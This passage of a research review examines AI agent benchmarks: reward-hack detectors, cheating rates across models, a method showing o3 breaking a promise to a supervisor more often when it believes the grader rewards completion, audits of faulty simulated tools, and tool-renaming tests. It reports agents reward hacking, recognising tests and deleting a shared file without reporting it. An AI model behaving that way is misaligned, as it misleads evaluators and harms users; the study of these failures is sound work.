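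A detector with a good hit rate can still produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. With *r* for the true cheating rate and *s* for the detector's hit rate, as before, and *f* for the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

Gabor and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs involved reward hacking. They report that METR's detector missed 16.7% of these cases and had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. At these rates, it would correctly flag 15 runs and wrongly flag about 35, so about three flags in ten would be right. People can check 50 flagged runs by hand, but a rule that automatically failed every flagged run would fail more legitimate runs than ones with reward hacking.

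Fixed rules detect cheating well when the designer knows which files are off limits. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a forbidden folder but not used its contents. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. But the rules might miss a new kind of exploit.

Two unrelated projects called TRACE address other weaknesses in detection. One, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), introduces a set of artificial, human-verified transcripts for testing detectors. In some, a user trusts the agent too readily and accepts its work, which could mislead a detector. The test is contrastive, so the detector can compare transcripts instead of judging each one alone. Because the cheats are known, researchers can measure hit rates without waiting for real cases, though the results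 may not carry over to cheats that arise naturally. Meerkat's 16 cases came from real runs, but nobody can calculate its hit rate from the 464 transcripts it searched without knowing how many cheats they contained.

The other TRACE, described in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), is a detection method that measures a model's reasoning effort to find reward hacking that its written reasoning does not reveal. The researchers tested it on mathematics and code, with loopholes both in the prompt and in the model that assigned the rewards. Such methods are needed because written reasoning is incomplete. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually in terms of efficiency, so a monitor looking for one would have missed the other 28%.

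### What a low cheating rate leaves open

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

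GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but small differences between the lowest scores mean little, because an agent that cheated one time in five in a single scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than exploiting a checker. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't file a report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers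 to train on them.

A low score could mean that the agent is trying to do what the user wants, or that it is trying to satisfy the checker and expects the checker to penalise cheating. Both agents would behave the same way whenever the checker rewards honest work. The Dreadnode trial has the same ambiguity, since its severe prompt told agents both what was forbidden and that someone was watching.

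In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a way to tell the two apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it as follows:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from an imaginary world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set of documents reverses these preferences.
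2. They train one copy of a model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. They give both copies the same task. If the copies behave differently, and each does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

In one task, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can then finish its coding work only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested two versions of o3 without safety training, one saved early in its reinforcement learning and one saved late. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. A tester who saw only the results for when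 the models believed honesty was rewarded might have concluded that the late version was more honest.

The method also distinguished models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack. It measured how much more often a model used a certain coding style when it believed that the grader preferred that style than when it believed that someone else did. Training to reward hack raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

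Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but models can recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the style the user preferred.

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, the results show that one model's honesty could depend heavily on what it believes about the grader, which a cheating rate alone would not reveal. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra, or any other low-scoring model, is reward-seeking. Running the same test on Astra would require retraining it, so Gray Swan would need OpenAI's help.

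## Audits of the simulated tools

A checker that compares every record in a database still depends on the tools that write those records. Suppose `cancel_order` returns "order cancelled, refund issued" but has no code to issue the refund. The designer produces the expected final database by running a reference solution with the same tool, so that database has no refund in it either. The agent's database matches it, so the agent passes even though the customer was never refunded.

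In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues published an audit of 34 simulated tools that should change stored data. The tools came from four benchmarks: τ²-Bench; MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated medical records; AgentDojo, a security benchmark; and MM-ToolSandbox, for agents that handle images as well as text. The researchers confirmed seven defects in the tools and one fault in a checker.

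### From a description to a test

In software engineering, a contract is a statement of what a piece of code requires from its caller and what it should do in return. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote contracts that a program can test, which they call executable contracts. The method has five steps:

1. **Find the promises.** The researchers look mainly in text that the agent can read, such as the tool's description, its list of arguments and the messages it returns.
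2. **Turn each promise into a clause.** A clause is a condition that a program can test. It may cover what must be true before the call, what the call should change, what it should leave alone, or which arguments should make a difference. A person or a language model writes the clause and cites the sentence behind it. A program then confirms that the sentence appears in the cited place.
3. **Choose test calls.** For each condition on a call, a program searches the starting data for one case that meets it and one that breaks it. For each argument that should have an effect, it prepares calls that differ only in that argument.
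4. **Call the tool from a fresh state.** Every test call gets a new copy of the environment. The program saves the data before and after the call and compares the two versions.
5. **Reach a verdict.** The program marks each clause as met, violated or untestable. A researcher then reads the source code before counting a violation as a defect.

Untestable clauses were common. On τ²-Bench, 96 of 180 clauses received this verdict because no test call reached the situation they described. For MedAgentBench, the researchers had no software to run the test calls, so they checked the code by hand.

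They sorted the possible defects into six classes and found four of them in the benchmarks. The examples for the other two are invented:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but makes none of the promised changes | MedAgentBench confirms a change to a medical record but never writes it |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call it should reject | τ²-Bench's telecom tool adds data to a suspended phone line |
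| Ignored argument | Changing an argument makes no difference to the stored data | AgentDojo's car rental tool repeats the end time in its confirmation but doesn't store it |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the promised changes but not others | τ²-Bench's airline tool cancels a reservation but never releases the seats |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls leaves the data in an impossible state | Not found; Dana's order would be both cancelled and delivered |
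| Reset leak | A restart does not restore the starting data | Not found; Dana's lamp would still be cancelled when the next agent began |

A single call can belong to two classes. AgentDojo's tool for scheduled payments can make a payment recurring but can't switch that setting off. If an agent tries, the payment stays recurring, but the tool reports that it has updated the payment.

### Billing a suspended phone line

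In τ²-Bench's telecom test, `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a phone line and bills the customer for it. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active and that it belongs to the customer. In simplified form, the clause for the first check is:

```
Source:  "Line status must be Active"
Before:  the line named in the call has the status Active
If not:  the tool returns an error and changes nothing
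```

The test program found a suspended line in the starting data and asked the tool to add 40 gigabytes. The tool should have refused, but it added the data, created an $80 bill and returned a success message. The source code contains the missing check only as a comment, which the computer skips.

For the telecom test, Barres and colleagues had a language model write the tools and a set of software tests, then corrected the code by hand until the tests passed. That process can't catch a tool failing to do something it is supposed to do if none of the tests covers it.

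No reference solution in the benchmark refuels an inactive line, so none triggers the defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues wanted to know what the checker would do if an agent did. They took the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution calls `refuel_data`, out of 2,285 generated tasks, and inserted a step that suspends the line just before the refuel. In a second version, they also inserted a step that reactivates the line just afterwards. They ran both versions with the original tool and with a repaired one:

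| Steps in the script | Passes with the original tool | Passes with the repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend, refuel | 312 of 1,120 | 0 of 1,120 |
| Suspend, refuel, reactivate | 1,120 of 1,120 | 0 of 1,120 |

The version that reactivates the line is the cleaner test, because without that step the line is still suspended at the end, and on 808 tasks that alone fails the run. With reactivation, the checker passes every run that billed a suspended line and fails every run in which the tool correctly refused. This happens because the checker tests for the extra data on the line, and a correct refusal leaves the line without it.

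The design fixed the figure of 1,120 in advance by including one path for each task that uses the tool. The figure is not a count of tasks that real agents passed undeservedly. The standard telecom test uses only 114 of the 2,285 tasks. The paths were fixed scripts with no language model, whereas a real agent that received the repaired tool's error could reactivate the line, try again and pass.

Comparing whole databases can also miss a defect, as in the airline test. Its checker compares the agent's final database with the one the reference solution produces. Both runs use the same `cancel_reservation`, which does not restore the cancelled seats, so if both cancel the same booking, the databases still match.

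### Medical records that never change

Half of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks require the agent to look something up, and the other half test whether it can make the right change to a record. The agent's read requests reach the simulated record system. For write requests, the harness checks only that the format is valid, then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing any record.

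The checker accepts that message as evidence. It searches the transcript for the message and inspects the contents of the request. For 60 of the 150 action tasks, it uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also reads some live data but still judges the write from the transcript. It never checks the record the agent tried to change. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this an ungrounded oracle, and it is the only checker fault in their total.

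By design, MedAgentBench does not execute writes. Its paper explains this and describes the scoring as a check on the contents of requests. The 12 models tested had success rates between 0% and 71.33% on the action tasks. These rates measure how often a model composed the right request, which is a useful skill, but not whether it can make a change and confirm that the change took effect.

A careful agent might be at a disadvantage in MedAgentBench. If it reread the record after writing to it, it would find its change missing and might repeat the request or report a failure. An agent that never checked would finish sooner. Some researchers plant false success messages to see whether agents notice them, but agents get no credit for noticing them in MedAgentBench.

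### What the audit missed

Of the seven tool defects, three were in AgentDojo, two in τ²-Bench, and one each in MedAgentBench and MM-ToolSandbox. Seven defects in 34 tools is not a representative rate, because the researchers already knew of defects in two of the benchmarks and deliberately included some faulty tools.

The researchers later completed the audit of AgentDojo and found that at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data don't match their descriptions. One of the five was among 12 tools they had selected before examining any. When an agent cancels a calendar event, the event should disappear from the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it.

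The true number may be higher, because the method misses most defects. When the researchers planted faults in real tools, the program caught 11 of the 44 on which it returned a verdict. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the fault but no test call revealed it, although some of those faults may not have changed the tool's behaviour.

False alarms were less common. Across the real tools and a small practice environment, all 25 of the program's flags on planted faults were correct. But it flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had designed to look like defects. In one, the test call set a reservation's baggage to the number of bags it already had. Nothing changed, so the program reported that the tool had ignored the argument.

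Reading the code revealed more faults than calling the tools. The researchers found seven of the original eight faults by hand, and a simple scan of the source code found the other. The test calls confirmed some of these faults but discovered none. On a set of 49 tools, only 14 of the scan's 23 flags were correct, and the researchers had modelled several of its rules on defects they already knew about. A designer therefore can't rely on a clean result from the scan or the test calls, and still needs someone to check each tool's code against its description.

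Designers can also compare a simulated tool with a version they trust. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to simulate tools. The simulator agreed with programmed tools from another benchmark in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after it examines the arguments. This comparison shows only that the two versions agree, so a faithful simulator will also reproduce errors in the trusted version, such as billing suspended lines.

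### When a simplification is harmless

Every simulation leaves something out, so the auditors needed a rule to separate defects from reasonable simplifications. They treated a simplification as harmless if the benchmark disclosed it to the agent. Explanations in a research paper or in source code comments didn't count. The airline tool's code writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that the agent never sees.

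τ²-Bench follows the rule elsewhere. Its airline instructions warn the agent that the cancellation tool doesn't check whether the airline's rules allow the cancellation, so the agent has to check. The telecom instructions have a similar warning about payment requests, but none about refuelling.

Under this rule, a designer can repair `refuel_data` by restoring the check or by removing the mention of it from the description. Both repairs are fair to the agent, but the first tests whether it responds sensibly to an error, while the second tests whether it looks up the line's status before acting.

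If MedAgentBench told agents that it doesn't execute writes, it would satisfy the rule, but people reading the scores could still mistake the action success rate for the share of records changed correctly. The notice would also remind the agent that it was being tested, which might change its behaviour. A reply that only acknowledged the request would avoid falsely claiming that the write was executed, without drawing attention to the simulation.

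Real tools are unreliable too, so a faulty simulation might arguably be good practice. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 cases in which a call to one of 15 scientific tools appeared to succeed but gave the agent incomplete or misleading information without warning. For example, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might present them as the full set. The researchers picked tools with suspected failures, so the number doesn't measure how often this happens.

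These cases are a good reason to include unreliable tools in a benchmark, but the designer has to know about each fault and score how the agent responds to it. The telecom checker instead rewards an agent for billing a suspended line.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reported their findings to three of the four benchmark teams in September 2026. The fourth team, which runs MM-ToolSandbox, doesn't accept outside reports. The community fixes that Barres and colleagues had already adopted improve τ²-Bench's tasks and scoring criteria, but the tools need a separate audit.

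### What a model could learn from a faulty tool

A model can memorise a tool's defects like any other fixed behaviour. In MedAgentBench, every valid write produces a success message, and confirming the change never improves the score. A model trained there could learn to skip the confirmation. In the telecom test, a model that refuels lines without checking their status never gets an error, so training gives it no incentive to start checking.

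Neither habit would show in the score, just as the habitual retry in Dana's shop would not. On a real system, a model that never confirms its writes would miss the ones that failed. A model used to adding data to any line might bill customers for data they can't use.

This is an inference, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did not test whether agents learn such quirks. If agents do, the medical quirk seems easier to learn because every write triggers it, while the telecom defect appears only when an agent refuels an inactive line.

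Research on training gives the inference some indirect support. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put selected faults back into verified simulated websites and trained agents on them. Faults that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, lowered the agents' success most. Faults in the markers that track progress also did harm, by corrupting database updates and making rewards unreliable. Errors in meaning were the most common faults in the unverified sites, but many had only a modest effect.

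In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build training environments for smaller models. Some environments gave responses or changed data in ways that broke the task's rules, and they warn that such faults pull training away from its target. One small model's score on τ²-Bench fell from 31.9% to 21.6% after it trained on environments built by an agent without the researchers' improvements. Faulty tools may not be the main cause, since only 21.4% of that agent's training tasks produced any variation in reward, and a model learns little from a task that always gives the same reward.

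Both studies measured overall success, so they don't show that a model learns a particular quirk and carries it to other tools. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model with the faulty `refuel_data` and another with the repaired version, then giving both copies the repaired tool and a customer with a suspended line. If the copy trained on the faulty tool much more often tried to refuel the line without checking its status, the fault would be the likely cause.

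## Experiments that change the names and formats of tools

An agent that has learned a simulated tool's quirks has probably learned its name too. Researchers can test for this by renaming the tool without changing what it does. An agent that relies on the tool's description should do just as well with the new name.

In February 2026, Gu and colleagues published a detailed experiment of this kind. Their method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), replaces each name with either a synonym or a meaningless symbol and keeps the description. In Dana's shop, the three versions might be:

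```
Original:  cancel_order(order_id, reason)
Synonym:   void_purchase(order_id, reason)
Symbol:    z2(order_id, reason)

Description in all three versions:
    Cancels an order that has not shipped, and refunds it.
```

A small program sits between the agent and the environment. It puts the new names into everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back into the old names, so the tools, tasks and checker stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the call. Several reviewers had to agree that each new name meant the same as the old one and made the task neither easier nor harder.

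### Models before and after training

Gu and colleagues used 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from a second benchmark, AgentGym. The environments include an online shop (WebShop), a text-based household (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld), databases and word games.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training an agent on a stronger model's recorded runs makes it depend on tool names. On AgentBench, they compared three OpenAI models with AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models that other researchers had trained on runs from the same environments. On AgentGym, they trained two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models and tested each one before and after training. The AgentGym comparison is better because only the training differs.

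With s₀ for the original score, s₁ for the score with synonyms and s₂ for the score with symbols, the drop is

D = s₀ − (s₁ + s₂) / 2.

A positive D means the score fell (the paper's own tables use the opposite sign). These are some of the AgentBench results:

| Model and test | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b, WebShop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 57.4 |
| AgentLM-70b, WebShop | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 | 49.0 |
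| AgentLM-70b, Database | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 | 34.4 |
| AgentLM-14b, Database | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, WebShop | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, WebShop | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | 18.5 |

The AgentGym drops were smaller. Averaged over the four models and ten environments, the score fell by 1.9 points before training and 8.1 after. Most of the increase came from two environments. On SciWorld the average drop rose from 5.8 points to 26.2, and on ALFWorld a gain of half a point became a drop of 18.9. On the other eight, the average drop rose from 1.7 points to 4.4.

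A drop doesn't mean that the training taught the model nothing useful. To see how much it taught, one can compare the trained and untrained models under the new names as well as the old. Averages for the four models are:

| AgentGym test | Gain from training, original names | Gain from training, new names |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 70.7 points | 63.8 points |
| SciWorld | 33.1 points | 12.7 points |
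| ALFWorld | 14.0 points | −5.4 points |

On WebShop, nine tenths of the gain from training remained after the tools were renamed, so the models had learned something general about shopping on that site. On SciWorld, a little over a third remained. On ALFWorld, training raised both Qwen3 models' scores by about 5 points under the original names but lowered them by 7 and 12.5 points under the new ones, so a developer who tested only with the original names would have missed the decline.

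### Agents that kept using the old names

In the transcript of one failed WebShop run, PIPE had renamed `click` to `press`. The agent called `click`, got an error message with the instruction to use `press`, and called `click` again. In a failed ALFWorld run, the agent kept writing "go to" after a message that the action was now "navigate to". Both agents had received the correct name in the instructions and again in the error message, so a lack of information doesn't explain the mistake.

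Gu and colleagues counted the calls that used a tool's old name. On SciWorld, the trained Gemma 3 4B made about 13 of these calls per task when synonyms replaced the tool names and 14 when symbols did, compared with 0.15 and 0.01 before training. The other three models showed the same pattern, making between 4 and 11 such calls per task after training.

SQLGym, a test of database queries, was the one exception. Its rewrite changed only the label that marks a block of code as SQL. The untrained Gemma 3 4B used the old label 6.9 times per task when the new one was a synonym. Programmers commonly use the old label, so the model had probably learned it from ordinary text. Memorised tool behaviour can therefore come from sources other than training on agent runs, and even an "untrained" model may have it.

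### Interface Reliance

A score can fall for many reasons, so Gu and colleagues also measured the preference for old names directly. They gave each tool two working names, the original and the synonym, and counted how often the agent used each. For task *k*, let *o* be the number of calls by original names and *s* the number by synonyms. Interface Reliance over *K* tasks is

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log( (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ) ).

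The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. The formula computes a ratio for each task and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a value of 3 means that the agent used the original names about three times as often as the changed ones. To allow for agents that choose whichever name comes first, the researchers ran every test twice, reversing the order the second time.

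Suppose an agent does three tasks in Dana's shop:

| Task | Calls by original name | Calls by synonym | Ratio with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 / 1 = 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 / 5 = 0.2 |

The product of the ratios is 2, and its cube root gives an IR of 1.26. The ratios for tasks 1 and 3 are reciprocals, so they cancel out. An ordinary average would give 2.4, because the first task's ratio would add 25 times as much to the total as the third's.

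On SciWorld, the four models had IR values of 0.2 to 0.9 before training and 2.7 to 7.7 after it. It is better to compare these values with each other than with 1, because some names are more natural than others. Gemma 3 12B started at 0.22, a clear preference for the synonyms, and ended at 4.20. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 in AgentBench's operating-system test without this training, perhaps because the test's original names include `bash`, the program's real name.

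### Where the evidence is weaker

Gu and colleagues conclude that training on recorded runs substantially increases reliance on tool names. Their AgentGym results for SciWorld support this well, since the comparison before and after training, the calls using old names and the IR values are all consistent with it. Several AgentBench results are harder to interpret.

GPT-5-mini had not trained on these runs, yet its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when symbols replaced the tool names. Something about the rewritten test must have been difficult or broken for at least one model without the suspected habit. One possible cause is that PIPE replaces a tool's name wherever it appears, even as an ordinary word. In TextCraft, a crafting game, `inventory` is both an action and a noun, so the symbol version of the prompt includes "look-up the game z2 by z2". This is harder to understand than the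 original, although GPT-5-mini's TextCraft score fell only from 95 to 94. Designers can avoid this problem by renaming tools only in their signatures.

If AgentLM-70b failed on the renamed WebShop tools because it kept calling the old names, it should have strongly preferred those names when both worked. Its IR of 0.93 does not show such a preference. The smaller model (AgentLM-14b in one table and 13b in another) had an IR of 1.00 at every value of α. This could mean that it used both names equally, but an agent that called neither name would also get a ratio of (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1. Raw call counts would distinguish the two cases. Without them, the fall from 61.2 to 4.4 shows that the model did badly on the renamed test, but not that a preference for old names was the reason.

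AgentBench's ALFWorld scores are less informative than they look. All of them are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 tasks, although the paper lists 50. If there were 20, AgentLM-14b's fall from 40 to 0 means it went from eight passes to none, while GPT-5-mini's fall from 60 to 50 is a difference of only two tasks. In this version, PIPE also renamed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which agents write before each part of their output, and left the household actions unchanged. AgentLM-13b's IR of 15.5, the highest in the study, therefore shows reliance on a familiar label format, but does not show whether the model understands its tools.

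Gu and colleagues suggest that models memorise names when they must learn many tools from few examples. SciWorld has 26 actions and ALFWorld has 13, while WebShop has two and the most training runs. AgentGym's weather test has 19 tools and only 311 training runs, about 16 per tool compared with 82 on SciWorld. If the suggestion fully explained the results, the trained models would have used old names most often on the weather test, but they almost never did. The test has only 20 tasks, so its scores are imprecise, but the number of tools clearly isn't the whole explanation.

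### Choosing when to stop training

The effect also changes during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and tested it after each one. On the database test, early training raised the score under the original names, lowered it under the new names and increased IR. Later, the score under the new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker on the operating-system test. On SciWorld, the gap remained through all eight epochs for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B.

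Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best score. If they look only at the original test, they may keep a version from the stage when the model depended most on tool names. Also running the renamed test would reveal this with little extra work. The study doesn't establish how many epochs are enough, because the pattern differed between environments.

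### Names that mislead

Renaming experiments began before PIPE. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, gave six models 105 user requests and a choice of tools, and altered the names of the tools and their arguments in increasingly disruptive ways. Three university students did the same tasks. This table shows how often GPT-4 and the students chose the right tool:

| Change to tools or arguments | GPT-4 | Students |
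|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Misspelt names | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Reversed or random names | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Names exchanged, or new arguments added | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Random names did not measurably lower GPT-4's accuracy, since a difference of 4 points could easily be chance with so few requests. Exchanging names lowered it much more. If the tool that lists orders is called `cancel_order`, its name contradicts its description, and the agent has to decide which to rely on. In half the cases in each row of changes, Ye and colleagues altered the arguments instead of the tool names, which they found had little effect on the choice of tool. If it had no effect, GPT-4's accuracy must have fallen to about 40% in the cases where tool names were exchanged.

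When tool names were misspelt, GPT models sometimes chose the right tool but corrected its name, writing "predict_age" for a tool whose name contained stray letters, and the call failed. Such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's errors in choosing tools at this level. These failures don't show a lack of understanding, because the model had understood the tool. A designer who wants to test understanding should use names that are new but correctly spelt.

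Names can affect which tool an agent chooses, and also whether it gathers the information that would justify an action before taking it, such as looking up an order before cancelling it. Forshaw built a benchmark called FACADE to measure whether agents gather this information first. Across 17 test designs and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Forshaw found that one change to a tool's name and description could turn fully exploitable behaviour into fully compliant behaviour. The size of the effect varied between the companies' models.

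The name and the description changed together, so this result can't be credited to the name alone. A description that tells the agent to check an order first is an instruction, and an agent that follows it is behaving correctly. Still, a new name may affect behaviour in a renaming test by implying something different from the old one. If `void_purchase` sounds more final than `cancel_order`, a careful agent might reasonably ask for confirmation again. Separating the effects of the name and the description would require four versions of the tool, pairing each name with each description.

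### Tools without descriptions

PIPE keeps the tool descriptions so that an agent can still work out what each tool does. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes them. Its simulated computer has 28 tools with names such as `fn_3d8a`, and the agent has to learn what each does by trying it. It also hides the names of the arguments and results, and replaces "success" and "failure" with random words. A call with the wrong arguments returns an error that lists the expected ones. Each agent attempts 20 series of five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task, and completes a series only if it solves all five.

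The 15 models completed an average of 93% of their series with ordinary names and 32% with scrambled names. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed every series with scrambled names, but needed about 81 to 116 actions instead of 25.

The average fall of 61 points is much larger than most drops in PIPE, but it doesn't measure memorisation. Removing the descriptions makes the task harder for any agent, so the argument from invariance doesn't apply. An agent can also fail because it stops exploring. GPT-5.4 completed only 10% of the series when only the names were scrambled, and all its failures under scrambled conditions came from ending the series early. When Toh and colleagues lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort, it completed 55% of the scrambled series instead of 100%, and it quit in all nine of its failures.

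The benchmark is more useful for studying how agents react when names change during a run. In one condition, seven of the 28 names move to different tools between tasks. Each task needs about four tools, so on average one of them will have a new name, and the agent has to call the old name once to find out. But Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.3 calls per task to names that had moved, and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.7. In one run, the old name of Qwen's file-search tool returned empty results, and the agent kept calling it with slightly different search terms. It had learned to use that name only minutes earlier, so an agent can keep using an old name without any special training.

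An agent can find the right tool efficiently by tracing the old names. Suppose the name that used to cancel orders now lists them. The agent tries the listing tool's old name next. If that name now runs a third tool, the agent tries that tool's old name, and so on until it finds the cancellation tool. The seven names move in a single loop, so an agent with an up-to-date list of names needs at most six extra calls, and 4.25 per task on average. At high reasoning effort, Sonnet 5 used about 7.5 times as many. It tried the correct next name within three actions 14.1% of the time, barely more than the 10.6% expected from guessing.

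Letting agents keep written notes on the tools helped some models, but notes can also preserve mistakes. With notes, Qwen's calls to moved names fell from 3.7 to 2.1 per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.4 to 2.8. Combining moved names with random failures and time limits reduced the average completion rate to 3%.

*Δτ-Bench* (2026) keeps the customer's request and the desired final records but replaces some tools with others that do the same work through different calls, and leaves some descriptions incomplete or out of date. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reports that coding agents behave differently when they get similar capabilities through different tools, such as direct file editing or code that they write and run. These tests resemble a software update more closely than PIPE does, but they can change how many steps a task takes, so a drop in the score is weaker evidence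 that the agent had memorised the old tools.

### Training that varies or hides names

If models memorise tool names because the names never change, developers could vary them during training. The most direct method is masking, which hides the names so that a model has to rely on the descriptions. *Hammer* (2024) applies masking to small models that run on a phone or laptop. The paper reports that models' scores varied greatly between benchmarks, often because naming conventions misled them. Its masked models did well across several benchmarks and outperformed larger models, which suggests that the benefit carries over to other collections of tools. But *Hammer* also added training examples in which no available tool was suitable, so the overall scores don't show how much masking contributed.

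Ye and colleagues instead trained a model on runs with altered names. Its accuracy in choosing tools ranged from 76% with ordinary names to 64% under the most disruptive changes, a smaller range than GPT-4's. But its training data contained the same types of alteration as the test, so it might still fail with a type it had never seen. *TL-Training* (2024) describes a model that matched or beat Ye and colleagues' model on the same test without training on altered names. Such training is therefore not the only way to make a model robust to altered names, though the two models differ in other respects.

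*Agent-FLAN* (2024) tries to improve the training data without masking names. Gu and colleagues describe its aim as separating the ability to follow a format from general reasoning. Its training environments include all six that Gu and colleagues took from AgentBench. When they renamed the tools, the Agent-FLAN model's WebShop score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. The other five scores hardly changed, but four of them started below 10 and had little room to fall. Only the database score, which stayed near 28, is good evidence of robustness.

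*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) varied the whole environment. GPT-4o invented settings, tasks and lists of actions, then played both the game master and the player, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The player made mistakes and corrected them after reading the game master's replies. Fu and colleagues kept the mistakes in the training text but trained the model to produce only the correct turns. They wanted to teach it to learn from feedback, which the agents that kept calling `click` had failed to do.

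AgentRefine then reworded ALFWorld's actions in five ways. A Llama 3 8B model trained on Agent-FLAN's data fell from 67.2% success to between 1.5% and 52.2%, depending on the wording. The AgentRefine model scored 44.8% with the original wording and between 44.8% and 54.5% with the others. Unlike the Agent-FLAN model, it had never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no memorised wording to rely on. Meta's general-purpose version of Llama 3 8B, included for comparison, was also steady, at 18% to 25%. The experiment therefore shows the harm of training on the test environment more clearly than the benefit of learning from mistakes.

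Tests that none of the three models had trained on are more informative. These are the success rates of the 8B models on a grid world (BabyAI), SciWorld, planning puzzles (PDDL) and text adventures (Jericho):

| Model | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Agent-FLAN's data | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Trained with AgentRefine's data | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
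| Meta's general-purpose version | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 0% |

AgentRefine's training carried over to unfamiliar actions much better than Agent-FLAN's. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 training examples, removing the mistakes and corrections lowered success on all four tests, including from 21.7% to 11.7% on the planning puzzles, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. AgentRefine's advantage over Meta's general-purpose model is less certain. When both models had 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, Meta's did better on all four tests, including 42.2% against 17.7% on SciWorld. Both started from the same base model, but Meta's had much broader training, which seems to have prepared it better for unfamiliar tools than AgentRefine's invented worlds did.

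## Experiments in which tools fail visibly

An agent that handles new tool names well may still have memorised how the tools fail. A renaming test would miss the habitual retry in Dana's shop, because the habit doesn't depend on the tool's name. A researcher can expose it only by changing how the tools fail.

### How a fault engine works

A fault engine is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and makes chosen calls fail. The designer sets three things:

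- **The trigger** determines which call fails. It can name a tool, a position in the run (such as the third call), a pattern in the arguments, or a probability.
- **The fault** is what the agent receives instead of the normal result. Common faults are a timeout, a rate limit (the tool refuses because it has had too many requests), a refused permission, and schema drift (the tool now rejects calls in the old form).
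- **The recovery rule** determines what, if anything, will get the agent past the failure.

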